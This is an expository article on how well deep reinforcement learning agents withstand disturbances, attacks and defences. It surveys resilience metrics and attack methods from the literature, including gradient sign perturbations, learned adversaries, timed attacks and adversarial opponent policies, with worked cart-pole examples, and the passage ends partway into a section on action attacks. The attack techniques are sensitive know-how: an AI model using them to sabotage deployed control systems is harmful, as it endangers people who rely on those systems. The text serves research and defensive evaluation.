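# Resilience of deep reinforcement learning systems to disturbances, attacks and their own defences

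## How a reinforcement learning system works and where it can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions, which lets the agent work from raw inputs such as camera images or readings from a robot's joints. Researchers have used the method to play Atari games and Go, control robots and steer high-altitude balloons.

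A deep reinforcement learning system usually learns in a simulator and then has to work in less tidy conditions. Its resilience has two parts: robustness, which is how much performance it keeps while something perturbs it, and recovery, which is how well and how fast performance returns afterwards. The disturbance can come from wind, a worn motor, an attacker or, less obviously, a protective component that the system's own engineers added. Some claims of resilience cover only the neural network, some cover the network running in its environment, and some cover the network together with an attacker and a defence. A result about the network alone may not hold once the environment or an attacker is included.

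### The loop

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard first exercise in reinforcement learning. Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks, has a version, described in its *Cart Pole* page, in which the pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. At every step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* gives a sample opening observation of roughly 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015. The agent then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the simulator computes the next four numbers and returns them with a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. *package fehu*, a port of the task to the OCaml programming language, sets the time step at 0.02 seconds, so a full 500-step episode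 lasts ten seconds.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, define it as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R and transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. In cart-pole the four numbers are the whole state, but a camera image of a road captures only part of it. A partially observable version of the model covers such cases by giving the agent an observation that is only probabilistically related to the state. Most work on attacks uses this version, according to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025).

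A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from some moment on, usually discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 a perfect cart-pole episode has a return of 500. With γ = 0.99 the figure is about 99, since rewards a few hundred steps away hardly count. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

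The main training methods differ in which of these quantities the network represents. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns an estimate of Q, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns the policy directly, making actions that did better than expected more probable while it compares the new policy with the old one. Actor-critic methods learn a policy, the actor, alongside an estimate of the return to expect from each state, the critic, which serves as the yardstick for the actor's choices. (PPO usually has a critic too, so the labels overlap.)

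### Where the loop can be disturbed

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of over sixty simulated tasks, built on the idea that something can go wrong at every point of this loop. Its "disruptors" replace the true state s with a perturbed ŝ before the policy reads it, alter the reward, change the chosen action a into a different â before it reaches the motors, or change the environment's own dynamics and reward function. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks, adopts the same scheme. If no disruptor changes its input, the task is an ordinary MDP, and the return in that case is the nominal performance, the baseline for all other results. Behzadan and Munir, who focus on attackers, add the agent's experience memory, the store of past steps from which methods such as DQN learn. The last source of disturbance is other agents.

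| Where | In cart-pole | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The reported angle is false | A sensor drifts | Someone alters the reading before it reaches the policy |
| Action | The cart receives a push the policy did not choose | A motor sticks | Someone replaces the command |
| Dynamics | The same push has a different effect | The track acquires friction | Someone loads the cart |
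| Reward and training data | The agent learns from false scores or records | A counter fails | Someone edits the experience memory |
| Other agents | A second machine shares the track | It gets in the way | Its owner has trained it to make the pole fall |

A false observation and a change in the dynamics can lead to the same wrong push, but they are different problems. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models the false observation, where the policy sees a perturbed state while the environment continues from the true one. Its example is a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position and hits a wall. When the dynamics change, the policy sees the true state, but its learned responses no longer fit. With the constants in OCaml's port and the standard equations of motion, one push changes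 the angular velocity of an upright pole by about 0.29 radians per second. If the pole is twice as long but has the same mass, the same push has half that effect. The literature uses "robust reinforcement learning" for both problems, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing them.

The policy that performs best in normal conditions can do worse than others when its observations are false. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state environment in which that policy earns nothing once an adversary can misreport the state, while a random policy, which does worse in normal conditions, still earns something. They also prove that against the worst-case adversary there may be no single policy that is best in every state, whereas an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has one.

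False rewards harm a policy only if they are present during training or if the policy keeps learning in use, because a policy with frozen weights does not use the reward. Behzadan and Munir describe a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal also fakes the reward, and the vehicle learns to navigate wrongly. Tampering with the motors can have the same result, because the experience memory then records actions that never took place.

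Gu and colleagues define a policy's score using the reward that the environment produces, while *OmniPiano* uses the reward after the disruptor has altered it. The two scores agree in expectation when the disruptor adds noise that averages to zero. With a biased disruptor, however, a policy can score well on the altered reward and still do the task badly.

Other agents can affect a policy only through the environment they share with it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by moving, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker wins 47% of the time, while one trained against that particular runner wins 86% of the time without ever standing up. Observing the blocker's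 contorted body on the ground is enough to disrupt the runner's policy.

### Why one error spreads

A policy's mistake changes what the policy observes next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that when a program learns by imitating an expert, its future observations depend on its earlier actions. This violates the usual assumption in machine learning theory that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

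In cart-pole, a push in the wrong direction changes the pole's rotation by about 34 degrees per second compared with the right push. A good policy can correct this if it has learned what to do in the resulting state. But a policy that balances well keeps the pole near upright most of the time, so its later training may include few of the states that errors lead to. If the pole starts upright and at rest, about nine pushes in the same direction topple it in less than a fifth of a second.

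Wu and colleagues note that the delay also makes attacks harder to design and their success harder to judge, because an attack's effect may take many steps to appear. Some wrong actions don't reduce the return at all. In cart-pole, each step survived earns the same reward, so a bad push loses no reward if the next push undoes it. The share of wrong actions, the nearest equivalent of a classifier's error rate, is therefore a poor substitute for the return over whole episodes. For the same reason, a proof about the network's output on one input establishes much less than a proof about a whole run.

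### The size of the perturbation and the attacker's knowledge

If a perturbation could be anything at all, hardly any policy would survive it, so researchers fix a limit in advance. The most common is a budget ε for each input feature. Around a true input s, the permitted inputs form the set

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε },

the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which means that every number in ŝ lies within ε of the corresponding number in s. A larger ε makes for a stronger adversary and asks more of the policy, as *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) spells out. The ball does not depend on who or what is behind the perturbation: *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has it cover sensor errors as well as an attacker who intercepts the signal.

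With ε = 0.02 in cart-pole, a pole that leans 0.01 radians to the right may appear to lean 0.01 radians to the left, which can reverse the sensible push. This ε is about a tenth of the pole angle at which the episode ends, but less than a hundredth of the distance from the centre at which the cart runs out of track. The same ε is therefore more severe for some features than for others, unless the features are rescaled first.

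In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered Atari images whose brightness values run from 0 to 1. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most ε = 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image with the usual 256 levels of brightness, so the result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of what an attacker could achieve through a camera. They also tried limiting the total change (an ℓ1 limit) instead of the change per pixel. Their policies read four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the equivalent total at ε = 0.001 is about 28, enough to turn 28 of those numbers from black to white. For equal ε, the ℓ1 limit did the most damage. In Pong, for instance, the most effective change it allowed was to paint a false ball below the real one.

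A budget may also limit how often an attacker can act, for example to one frame in every N, an option that Behzadan and Munir include. None of these limits applies to the blocker on the ground, which can do anything the simulator's physics allows.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the policy network's architecture and weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the weights, but what else it knows or can do varies from paper to paper, so results labelled "black-box" can describe rather different attacks. Huang and colleagues test two versions. In the first, the attacker knows the training environment, the algorithm and the architecture, but not the random numbers from which training started. In the second, it does not know the algorithm either. In both, the attacker trains a substitute policy, finds perturbations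 that fool it, and reuses them against the target. The attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but they still did significant harm in most games. The attacker in Gleave and colleagues also cannot see the weights, but it can play against the victim without limit, and it trained for 20 million time steps.

### Disturbance, attack and a defence in place

A resilient system has to keep working during a disturbance, under attack, and with a defence in place. Showing that it works in one of these conditions is weak evidence that it will work in the others.

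A disturbance occurs without an attacker. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of PPO agents that control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell more when the noise appeared only after training.

An attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most harm. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found crafted perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than random noise against a Pong agent. When Gu and colleagues used a large language model to choose the noise for a simulated four-legged robot, the robot lost more reward than under uniform random noise from the same range. Tests with random noise can therefore make a system look much safer than it is, and so can a safety proof that assumes the observations are accurate. Behzadan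 and Munir observe that an attacker who perturbs the sensors can force a vehicle into a collision even if its policy is provably safe.

A defence is anything the system's builders add to its training or operation to protect it, but it can also make the system perform worse. Gleave and colleagues "masked" their runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical one. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, but it lost 78% of games to the ordinary blocker, up from 47% without the mask. On these figures, the mask improves the runner's overall results only if more than about a quarter of all opponents are adversarial, assuming no attacker adapts to it.

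Damage can also occur during training. Zhang and colleagues report that naive adversarial training, in which the agent practises on perturbed states, made learning unstable and lowered performance in most environments, or added little protection against strong attacks. Such training does not have to lower performance, since their own method improved it in several environments even with no adversary present.

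Many test environments in this field are games, so "defence" can also mean an opponent's attempt to stop the policy from scoring. A policy that has learned to score goals, for example, must cope with both good goalkeepers and strange ones. An opponent's defensive strategy counts as the behaviour of another agent, and it becomes an attack when someone has chosen it to make the policy fail.

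## Measuring robustness and recovery

Researchers who measure robustness and resilience do not agree on what the words mean. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) follows an older engineering usage, in which robustness is how well a system withstands an unexpected change without losing performance, and resiliency is how quickly it recovers from damage. *Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design* (2019) likewise ties resilience to what happens after an event that robustness and security have failed to stop. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), however, defines resilience as the largest disturbance under which a controller still meets a written requirement, which leaves out recovery. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and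 colleagues (2026) use the word to cover a phase of resistance followed by one of recovery. Two papers can therefore rank the same two policies in opposite orders and both be right by their own definitions.

### Counting forced actions

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, build their definitions on adversarial regret, the return that an attack costs the policy:

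R_adv(T) = R_nominal(T) − R_perturbed(T)

where T is the end of the episode or some other horizon. A cart-pole policy that normally scores 500 and scores 38 under attack has a regret of 462. Test-time robustness is then the greatest regret that an attacker can cause with at most δ_max perturbations. Test-time resilience is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the greatest possible loss. The two scales run in opposite directions, since a high resilience figure is good and a high robustness figure is bad.

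Robustness and resilience both come from a single curve, D(n), the greatest regret that n perturbations can cause. Robustness is the height of the curve at n = δ_max, and resilience is the value of n at which the curve stops rising. Neither definition covers recovery after an attack ends.

Behzadan and Hsu train a second agent as the adversary, because there are about 255 billion ways to choose five steps to attack in a 500-step episode. At each step, the adversary observes the state of the task and the action that the target policy is about to take. It then either does nothing or forces the action with the lowest value by the target's own estimates. The adversary loses one point for each forced action, and at the end of the episode it receives 500 minus the target's score. If the target scores 9 after seven forced actions, the adversary's total is 491 − 7 = 484 points. Training stops when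 the regret has reached its maximum and the average number of forced actions has held roughly steady for 200 episodes. Behzadan and Hsu then run the trained adversary against the target for more episodes and average the results.

The method needs the target's action values, which a DQN policy already computes. For an actor-critic policy, Behzadan and Hsu compute them from the critic, as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When the tester cannot see a policy's internals, they propose training an imitation of it and using the imitation's values.

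In this method, the adversary always succeeds when it tries to force an action. Behzadan and Hsu chose this to separate two weaknesses that earlier attacks had mixed: a network may respond wrongly to an altered input, and a policy may be unable to cope with the state that a wrong action leads to. Their adversary tests only the second, so the method has no input budget ε, and a good result does not show that the network resists altered inputs.

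They tested three cart-pole policies, which they had trained with DQN, with PPO2 (an implementation of PPO) and with A2C (an actor-critic method).

| Target policy | Forced actions, no limit | Return lost, no limit | Return lost, limit of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491.15 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490.47 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488.16 | 224 |

When the adversary could force any number of actions, about seven to nine were enough to remove nearly all of each policy's return. The pole fell after roughly nine steps under DQN, ten under PPO2 and twelve under A2C, and the adversary had forced most of those steps. About nine pushes in one direction topple an upright pole under any policy, so these counts depend more on the physics of the cart than on the policy. With a limit of five forced actions, the policy had a chance to act again while the pole could still be saved, and the three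 policies differed widely. A2C kept about 276 of its 500 points, while DQN kept fewer than 38. This limited attack is the closest the experiment comes to testing recovery, although Behzadan and Hsu report the result as robustness.

The adversary can exceed the limit of five actions, but it then loses five points for each extra forced action instead of one. Three extra actions would lose it 15 points, while toppling the A2C policy's pole at once would gain it more than 260, so a well-trained adversary should exceed the limit. Behzadan and Hsu describe the A2C figure as the "best 5-action indication of convergence" in the training curve, which suggests it comes from an intermediate stage of training. The gap between DQN and the other two may be real, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

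The paper calls the unlimited counts a loose lower bound on resilience, but they could be too low or too high. A real attacker would sometimes fail to force the action it wanted, and so would need more attempts than this ideal one. But training does not always find the best adversary, and a better one might need fewer. The experiment also covers a single toy task, with one set of training parameters per algorithm, so its ranking of three policies from 2019 is weak evidence about the algorithms behind them. The adversaries attacked mostly in the first steps of an episode, contrary to an earlier assumption that attacks work best near the end. This timing may be peculiar to cart-pole, which gives one point for every step survived, so an early fall loses the most points. The pattern could well be different in a game that gives points only at the finish.

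### Return during a disturbance and after it

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that Behzadan and Hsu treat resilience as a feature of robustness. They study teams of agents that share one reward, and they separate the two properties by time. Their robustness is the expected return while the perturbation lasts:

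J_robust(π) = E over u ∼ U, s₀ ∼ ρ₀ of E_{π,u} [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = 0

Here u is a perturbation drawn from a set U, ρ₀ is the usual distribution of starting states, and the subscript π,u means that the policy acts while u disturbs it. Their resilience is the expected return from the state in which the perturbation has left the system:

J_resilience(π) = E over u ∼ U, s_u ∼ ρ_u of E_π [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed from t = t_u

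The episode starts in the perturbed state s_u, which the system reached at time t_u, and no further perturbation occurs, so what Li and colleagues call resilience is only recovery.

The two scores are less independent than the formulas suggest. In the experiments, each policy starts its recovery test from a perturbed state that it reached itself, so a policy that resists well tends to start from a milder state than one that resists badly. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* notes that, for systems in general, the length of a recovery usually depends on the extent of the damage, and a system without robustness often fails beyond recovery. Comparing recovery on its own would require starting all the policies in the same perturbed states.

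Li and colleagues ran their tests in four simulated environments: pairs of robot hands handling objects, swarms of small quadrotor drones, road traffic, and voltage control in a power network. They call these real-world environments because the simulators copy existing robots or use real traffic and grid data. Of the 13 kinds of uncertainty, six affect observations, six affect actions and one affects the environment. For observations and actions, they used random noise, an attack that does the most harm at each step, and an attack learned over whole episodes. They applied each either weakly to every agent or more strongly to one. For the environment, they drew 50 variations of settings such as obstacle size and reported the worst result, although their formula uses an average. Some of these settings, such as the collision penalty, are part of the reward, so a lower score in this category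 does not necessarily mean that the drones flew worse.

They also varied 15 hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the width of the network. Changing one at a time gave 34 versions. With 18 tasks, five random seeds and 27 test conditions (one undisturbed, 13 for robustness and 13 for recovery), there were 82,620 experiments. On that count, most were tests rather than training runs, since about 3,060 trained teams were each tested 27 times.

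Teams that performed better in undisturbed conditions tended to withstand mild perturbations better and recover better from them. This link weakened as perturbations did more damage. The correlation between robustness and recovery was also small under severe perturbations. Nominal performance is therefore a poor guide to robustness and recovery unless a system faces only small errors.

Robustness did not transfer well from one kind of uncertainty to another. Li and colleagues correlated the results for all pairs of the 13 kinds and found much lower correlations between the observation, action and environment groups than within each group. Correlations were also lower between weak perturbations of every agent and strong perturbations of one agent than within either type. They overstate the result by calling such kinds "uncorrelated", because their statistical test shows that the correlations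 differ, not that any of them is zero. Still, testing a team only with noisy actions reveals little about how it will handle noisy sensors. Among the algorithms, MADDPG, which adds noise to its actions throughout training, coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent relatives of PPO, coped better with disturbed observations.

Hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. When Li and colleagues picked the best combination for each task, nominal performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and recovery by 60.34%. The same settings also helped ERNIE, an existing method for training robust teams, with gains of 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96% respectively. These figures probably overstate the gains to expect under new conditions, because Li and colleagues chose each combination for its combined score on nominal performance,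 robustness and recovery, then reported the gains on those same scores. They also found that robustness to the uncertainties tested may not carry over to others.

Some of the recommendations should generalise better. Setting the critic's learning rate above the actor's helped on average, as did keeping the best policy seen during training instead of the last one. Other results depend on the task. Generalised advantage estimation, a standard way to smooth the critic's estimates, lowered all three scores on average in the main study. But when Li and colleagues switched it off in a separate check on a simulated runner controlled jointly by several agents, the return fell from about 19,270 to 6,630.

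Two case studies with pairs of drones show that robustness and recovery do not always occur together. (The paper's appendix swaps their headings, but the descriptions are clear.) In one, each drone had to fly to its own goal. The drones managed this both in undisturbed conditions and from a perturbed starting state, so they recovered well and counted as resilient. They were not robust, because when an attacker kept adding small errors to their observations, they reached the right area but could not hold their positions.

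In the other case, both drones had to reach a shared goal among obstacles. They still reached it, with minor collisions, when the obstacles became larger and more numerous, so they were robust to that change. The recovery test started them close to the goal with no disturbance, which should have been easy. One drone accelerated too fast, overshot and had to turn back, and afterwards neither could settle at the goal. Li and colleagues attribute this to state aliasing, in which the policy responds to a situation as it would to a similar one from training, even though the new situation calls for a different response. In the other tests, where the drones started farther away, they accelerated smoothly and settled at the goal.

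### Two policies that swap rank

Suppose two policies each have a nominal return of 100 an hour. A disturbance lasts for one hour, and an undisturbed hour follows. Policy A's return is 90 during the disturbance but only 60 in the hour after it, while policy B's is 55 and then 98. A does worse once the disturbance is over, which is similar to how the drones that overshot their goal behaved.

| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
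|---|---|---|---|
| Return during the disturbance | 90 | 55 | A |
| Return afterwards | 60 | 98 | B |
| Average over both hours | 75 | 76.5 | B |
| Lowest hourly return | 60 | 55 | A |
| Regains at least 95 | No | Yes | B |
| Survives if the task fails below 58 | Yes | No | A |

By Li and colleagues' formulas, A is more robust and B is more resilient. Their average returns are nearly equal, but this depends on how long the disturbance lasts. If disturbances take up a fraction w of the time, A averages 60 + 30w and B averages 98 − 43w, so A's average is higher only when w is above about 52%. For a drone that meets an occasional gust, B is the better choice, provided that a return of 55 does not mean a crash. If it does, B cannot recover and earns nothing in the second hour, which lowers its average from 76.5 to 27.5.

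### What each measure leaves out

Engineers often turn the average into an area. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) describes a ratio in which P(t) is the actual performance, P_R(t) is the performance that the system would have had without the disruption, and t_f and t_h mark the start and end of the period:

R = ∫ P(t) dt / ∫ P_R(t) dt, from t_f to t_h

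Over the two hours of the example, A scores 0.75 and B 0.765. As the observation period lengthens, B's ratio rises towards 0.98 while A's falls towards 0.60. The ratio can also be the same for a long, slight loss and a short, total one, because ten hours at 90% and one hour of blackout both lose the equivalent of one hour at full performance.

An agent's total reward can stay high even when it needs more actions to earn it. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested a reinforcement learning agent that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. The perturbations falsified the agent's measurements but did not change the grid itself. Under random errors, the total reward mostly stayed above 90% of normal, but the reward per action was much lower because the agent took more switching actions. In a real grid, unnecessary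 actions often cost money.

The area between the normal and the disturbed reward curves was a worse measure. An attacker that Tjhay and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning cut both the total reward and the time before grid failure to less than 30% of normal. Yet the area per 1,000 steps was 109 under this attacker, compared with 146 when random errors began with a probability of 40% at each step. This is probably because no steps are counted after the grid fails. The area also varied erratically under random errors, going from 47 to 146 to 55 as the probability rose from 20% to 40% to 60%. With 35 episodes per condition, differences of this size may be mostly noise.

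A worst-case measure depends on how hard someone has searched for the worst case. In the same grid, an attacker that followed estimated gradients left the agent with more than 90% of its normal reward. That test alone would have suggested that the agent was robust, but the trained attacker defeated it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the trained attacker could also replace readings with zero or very large numbers, while the gradient attacker had to stay within 10% of the true value. Random search can also miss the worst case. If one environment setting in a hundred is disastrous, 50 random draws will miss all such settings about 60% of the time. Even a correct worst case does not show how often it occurs, so a policy that fails once in a million runs can have the same worst case as one that fails every day.

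Measuring recovery time requires deciding when a system has recovered. Tjhay and colleagues measure from the lowest point of the reward to the highest point after it, whether or not the agent has returned to normal. Even policy A would have a recovery time by this rule, so they report the highest level regained separately. Recovery time also depends on the signal used. Under the trained attacker, at five minutes a step, restoration took about 517 steps (43 hours) when measured by the reward and 1,057 steps (88 hours) when measured by how closely the grid's state matched its undisturbed state. An operator who looked only at the reward would have thought the recovery complete while the grid was still in an unusual configuration.

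Some recovery scores fail on a simple check. Garcés and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune conventional controllers of a simulated plant, and attacked the signal from its sensor. One of their indices, adaptive capacity, is

AdC = 1 − MSE_post / MSE_pre, cut off at 0 and 1

where MSE_pre is the mean squared error before the attack and MSE_post the error after recovery. A controller that returns to its old accuracy has equal errors and scores 0, the same as a controller that never recovers. To score 0.5 it would need half the squared error that it had before anyone attacked it. Garcés and colleagues read values between 0 and 1 as partial recovery, with an error still above the old level, but by the formula such values occur only when the error has fallen below it. They conclude that no controller was best at once on resilience, computing cost and accuracy. That is plausible, though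 their resilience rankings rest partly on this index.

Failure rates are easy to understand, and they matter most when a failure is irreversible. But they don't distinguish between results on the safe side of the threshold. A cart-pole policy that holds the pole still and one that lets it swing to 11 degrees both score 500. *RESMETRIC* (2025) compares classifiers over successive batches of data and counts the time each spends below 80% accuracy. One model was below 80% throughout and the others stayed above it until near the end, so the count could not rank the others for most of the run.

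Success rates can also hide differences in how systems recover. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, a 2026 study, tested simulated household robots that rely on large language models, not on the kind of policies discussed here. Two methods completed 56.3% and 55.8% of the tasks, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. This cost measures the extra planning, movement and risk between a robot leaving its normal course and returning to it, relative to the work that remained. Physical disturbances raised it from 11.6 to 36.3 in successful runs. Because that comparison excludes runs that never recovered, a system that fails every hard case can show a low recovery cost based on the easy ones.

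## Attacks on observations, actions and training, and hostile opponents

Attacks on reinforcement learning policies have become much stronger since the first experiments of 2017. Early attacks were designed to make the network choose a wrong action at each time step. Later ones target the return over the whole episode, interfere with training, or work without altering the policy's inputs.

### A true state and a false report

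Most attacks on observations fit a model that Zhang and colleagues call the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds to an ordinary MDP the set B(s) of permitted false observations, from which an adversary picks one at each step. For a fixed policy, the expected return under the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ ∈ B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

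The false state ŝ appears only in the policy term, because the environment continues from the true state s. The V(s′) on the right is also a value under attack, so the equation accounts for more false reports at later steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the worst-case return, so that return can be computed for a small problem with known dynamics.

They also limit the damage in terms of how much a permitted report can change the policy's action probabilities. The loss is at most α times the largest such change, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where

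α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, yet no policy can lose more than 100. The limit is therefore informative only if false reports shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It supports the view that smooth policies, which respond similarly to similar inputs, are safer, but it will seldom give a useful guarantee.

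A policy can be fragile even if it doesn't use a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes a small grid with a target and several traps, in which a lookup table stores the best action for every cell. An adversary that reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one can make the agent walk into traps repeatedly. A policy that compressed its past observations and actions into eight internal states earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary. This policy was computed for that adversary alone, so a new one might still beat it.

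### The gradient sign attack

The fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used against image classifiers, is the simplest way to find a harmful observation:

ŝ = s + ε · sign( ∇ₛ L(s, a*) )

Here a* is the action the policy would normally choose, and L is a loss that grows as the policy becomes less likely to choose it. The attack shifts every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

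Suppose a policy scores one action 0.4 higher than another, and this margin depends on two inputs with weights 2 and −3. An attack that lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε reduces the margin to 0.4 − 2ε − 3ε = 0.4 − 5ε, so the choice flips when ε exceeds 0.08. At ε = 0.1 the attack always succeeds, while uniform random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 on each input flips the choice about 2% of the time, because it rarely moves both inputs far enough in the right directions.

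The gap between the effect of an attack and that of random changes of the same size widens with the number of inputs. When an Atari policy reads 28,224 pixel values, the attack's small effects through each pixel add up, whereas those of random changes mostly cancel. If all the weights had the same magnitude, random changes of ±ε would typically move the margin only 1/168 as far as the attack does (168 is the square root of 28,224). This is why changes too faint to see can have a large effect.

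Real networks are not linear, so stronger versions of the attack take several small gradient steps and recompute the gradient each time. With ten steps and ε = 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary image, Zhang and colleagues cut a DQN agent's score in Pong from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, and in Freeway from 34 to 0.

### Planning the whole episode

The gradient sign attack changes the agent's current action without considering what follows, and a wrong action may not reduce the agent's reward. Some attacks improve on this by looking for the action with the lowest estimated value, but those estimates usually assume that the policy will act normally afterwards. For example, if a robot is on a path beside a drop, one false observation that moves it a step nearer the edge barely lowers the estimated value, because the robot would normally step back. An attacker who can also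 falsify the next observation can stop it from stepping back.

When the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which it observes the true state, chooses a false observation to give the agent, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use this to train attackers by reinforcement learning, and regard the earlier gradient attacks as a first-order approximation of the optimal attack. Such an attacker does not need the victim's weights, but it must run the victim many times and observe the states and rewards.

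*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* compares the approaches on PPO agents that control simulated robots. Each result is an average return over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,261 | 5,486 |
| Largest change in the action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,759 | 1,836 |
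| Lowest estimated value | 794 | 1,336 | 268 | 489 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |

The negative returns occur because the learned adversary made the robots move backwards. On Ant, a four-legged robot, random noise reduced the agent's return by only 7%. The comparison slightly favours the last two attacks, since their figures are the best results from several attacker settings.

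The paper rightly puts "optimal" in quotation marks when it describes its trained adversary. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced an attack that lowered returns further in most cases, most clearly on Ant, although it needs knowledge of the victim's network. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) matched or surpassed mainstream attacks with perturbations that depend on earlier ones. In theory, this memory should not help against a fixed policy without memory if the attacker sees the full state, because the best solution to an MDP depends only on the present state. An advantage in that setting would mean that earlier attackers were not optimal.

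### Choosing the moment

An attacker can also do great harm with few false observations. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the policy strongly preferred its best action to its worst. In Pong, a false image has no effect on the score while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is close. In five Atari games, the timed attack reduced the return as much as an attack on every frame, with about a quarter as many false images. A second attack steered agents to a state the attacker chose in more than 70% of attempts. An attacker could use this method to cause a particular accident rather than just lower the agent's score.

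Later attacks needed even fewer steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that one or two well-chosen steps were enough in Atari games, compared with five or six for Lin and colleagues' method. In TORCS, a driving simulator, one step had the same effect as about 80. Limiting how often an attacker can act is therefore weak protection if the attacker can choose when to act. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their world, perturbs every nth frame to find the lowest frequency that destabilises the agent. Because the timing does not depend on the state of the task, an agent that passes may still fail against fewer, better-timed perturbations.

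Waiting for the right moment to attack doesn't always help, and there is little to gain from it on an unstable system like cart-pole. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), a learned attacker jammed a conventional controller rather than a learned policy. On a pendulum and on cart-pole, it started at once and needed 34 and 35 time steps of jamming to make 95% of episodes fail, compared with 30 for an attacker that jammed from the start. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned attacker needed 31 steps, while the other needed more than 80. It began almost immediately there too, so its advantage seems to come from how it spaced the jamming.

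### Actions, rewards and backdoors

An attacker who replaces the action after the policy has chosen it bypasses the network, so making the network less sensitive to its inputs does not defend against this attack. If the policy has no memory and the attacker can impose any action, replacing actions can do at least as much harm as falsifying observations at the same steps, because a false observation can only lead the policy to an action that the attacker could have imposed directly. This may not hold for a policy with memory, because a false observation may also corrupt what the policy remembers.

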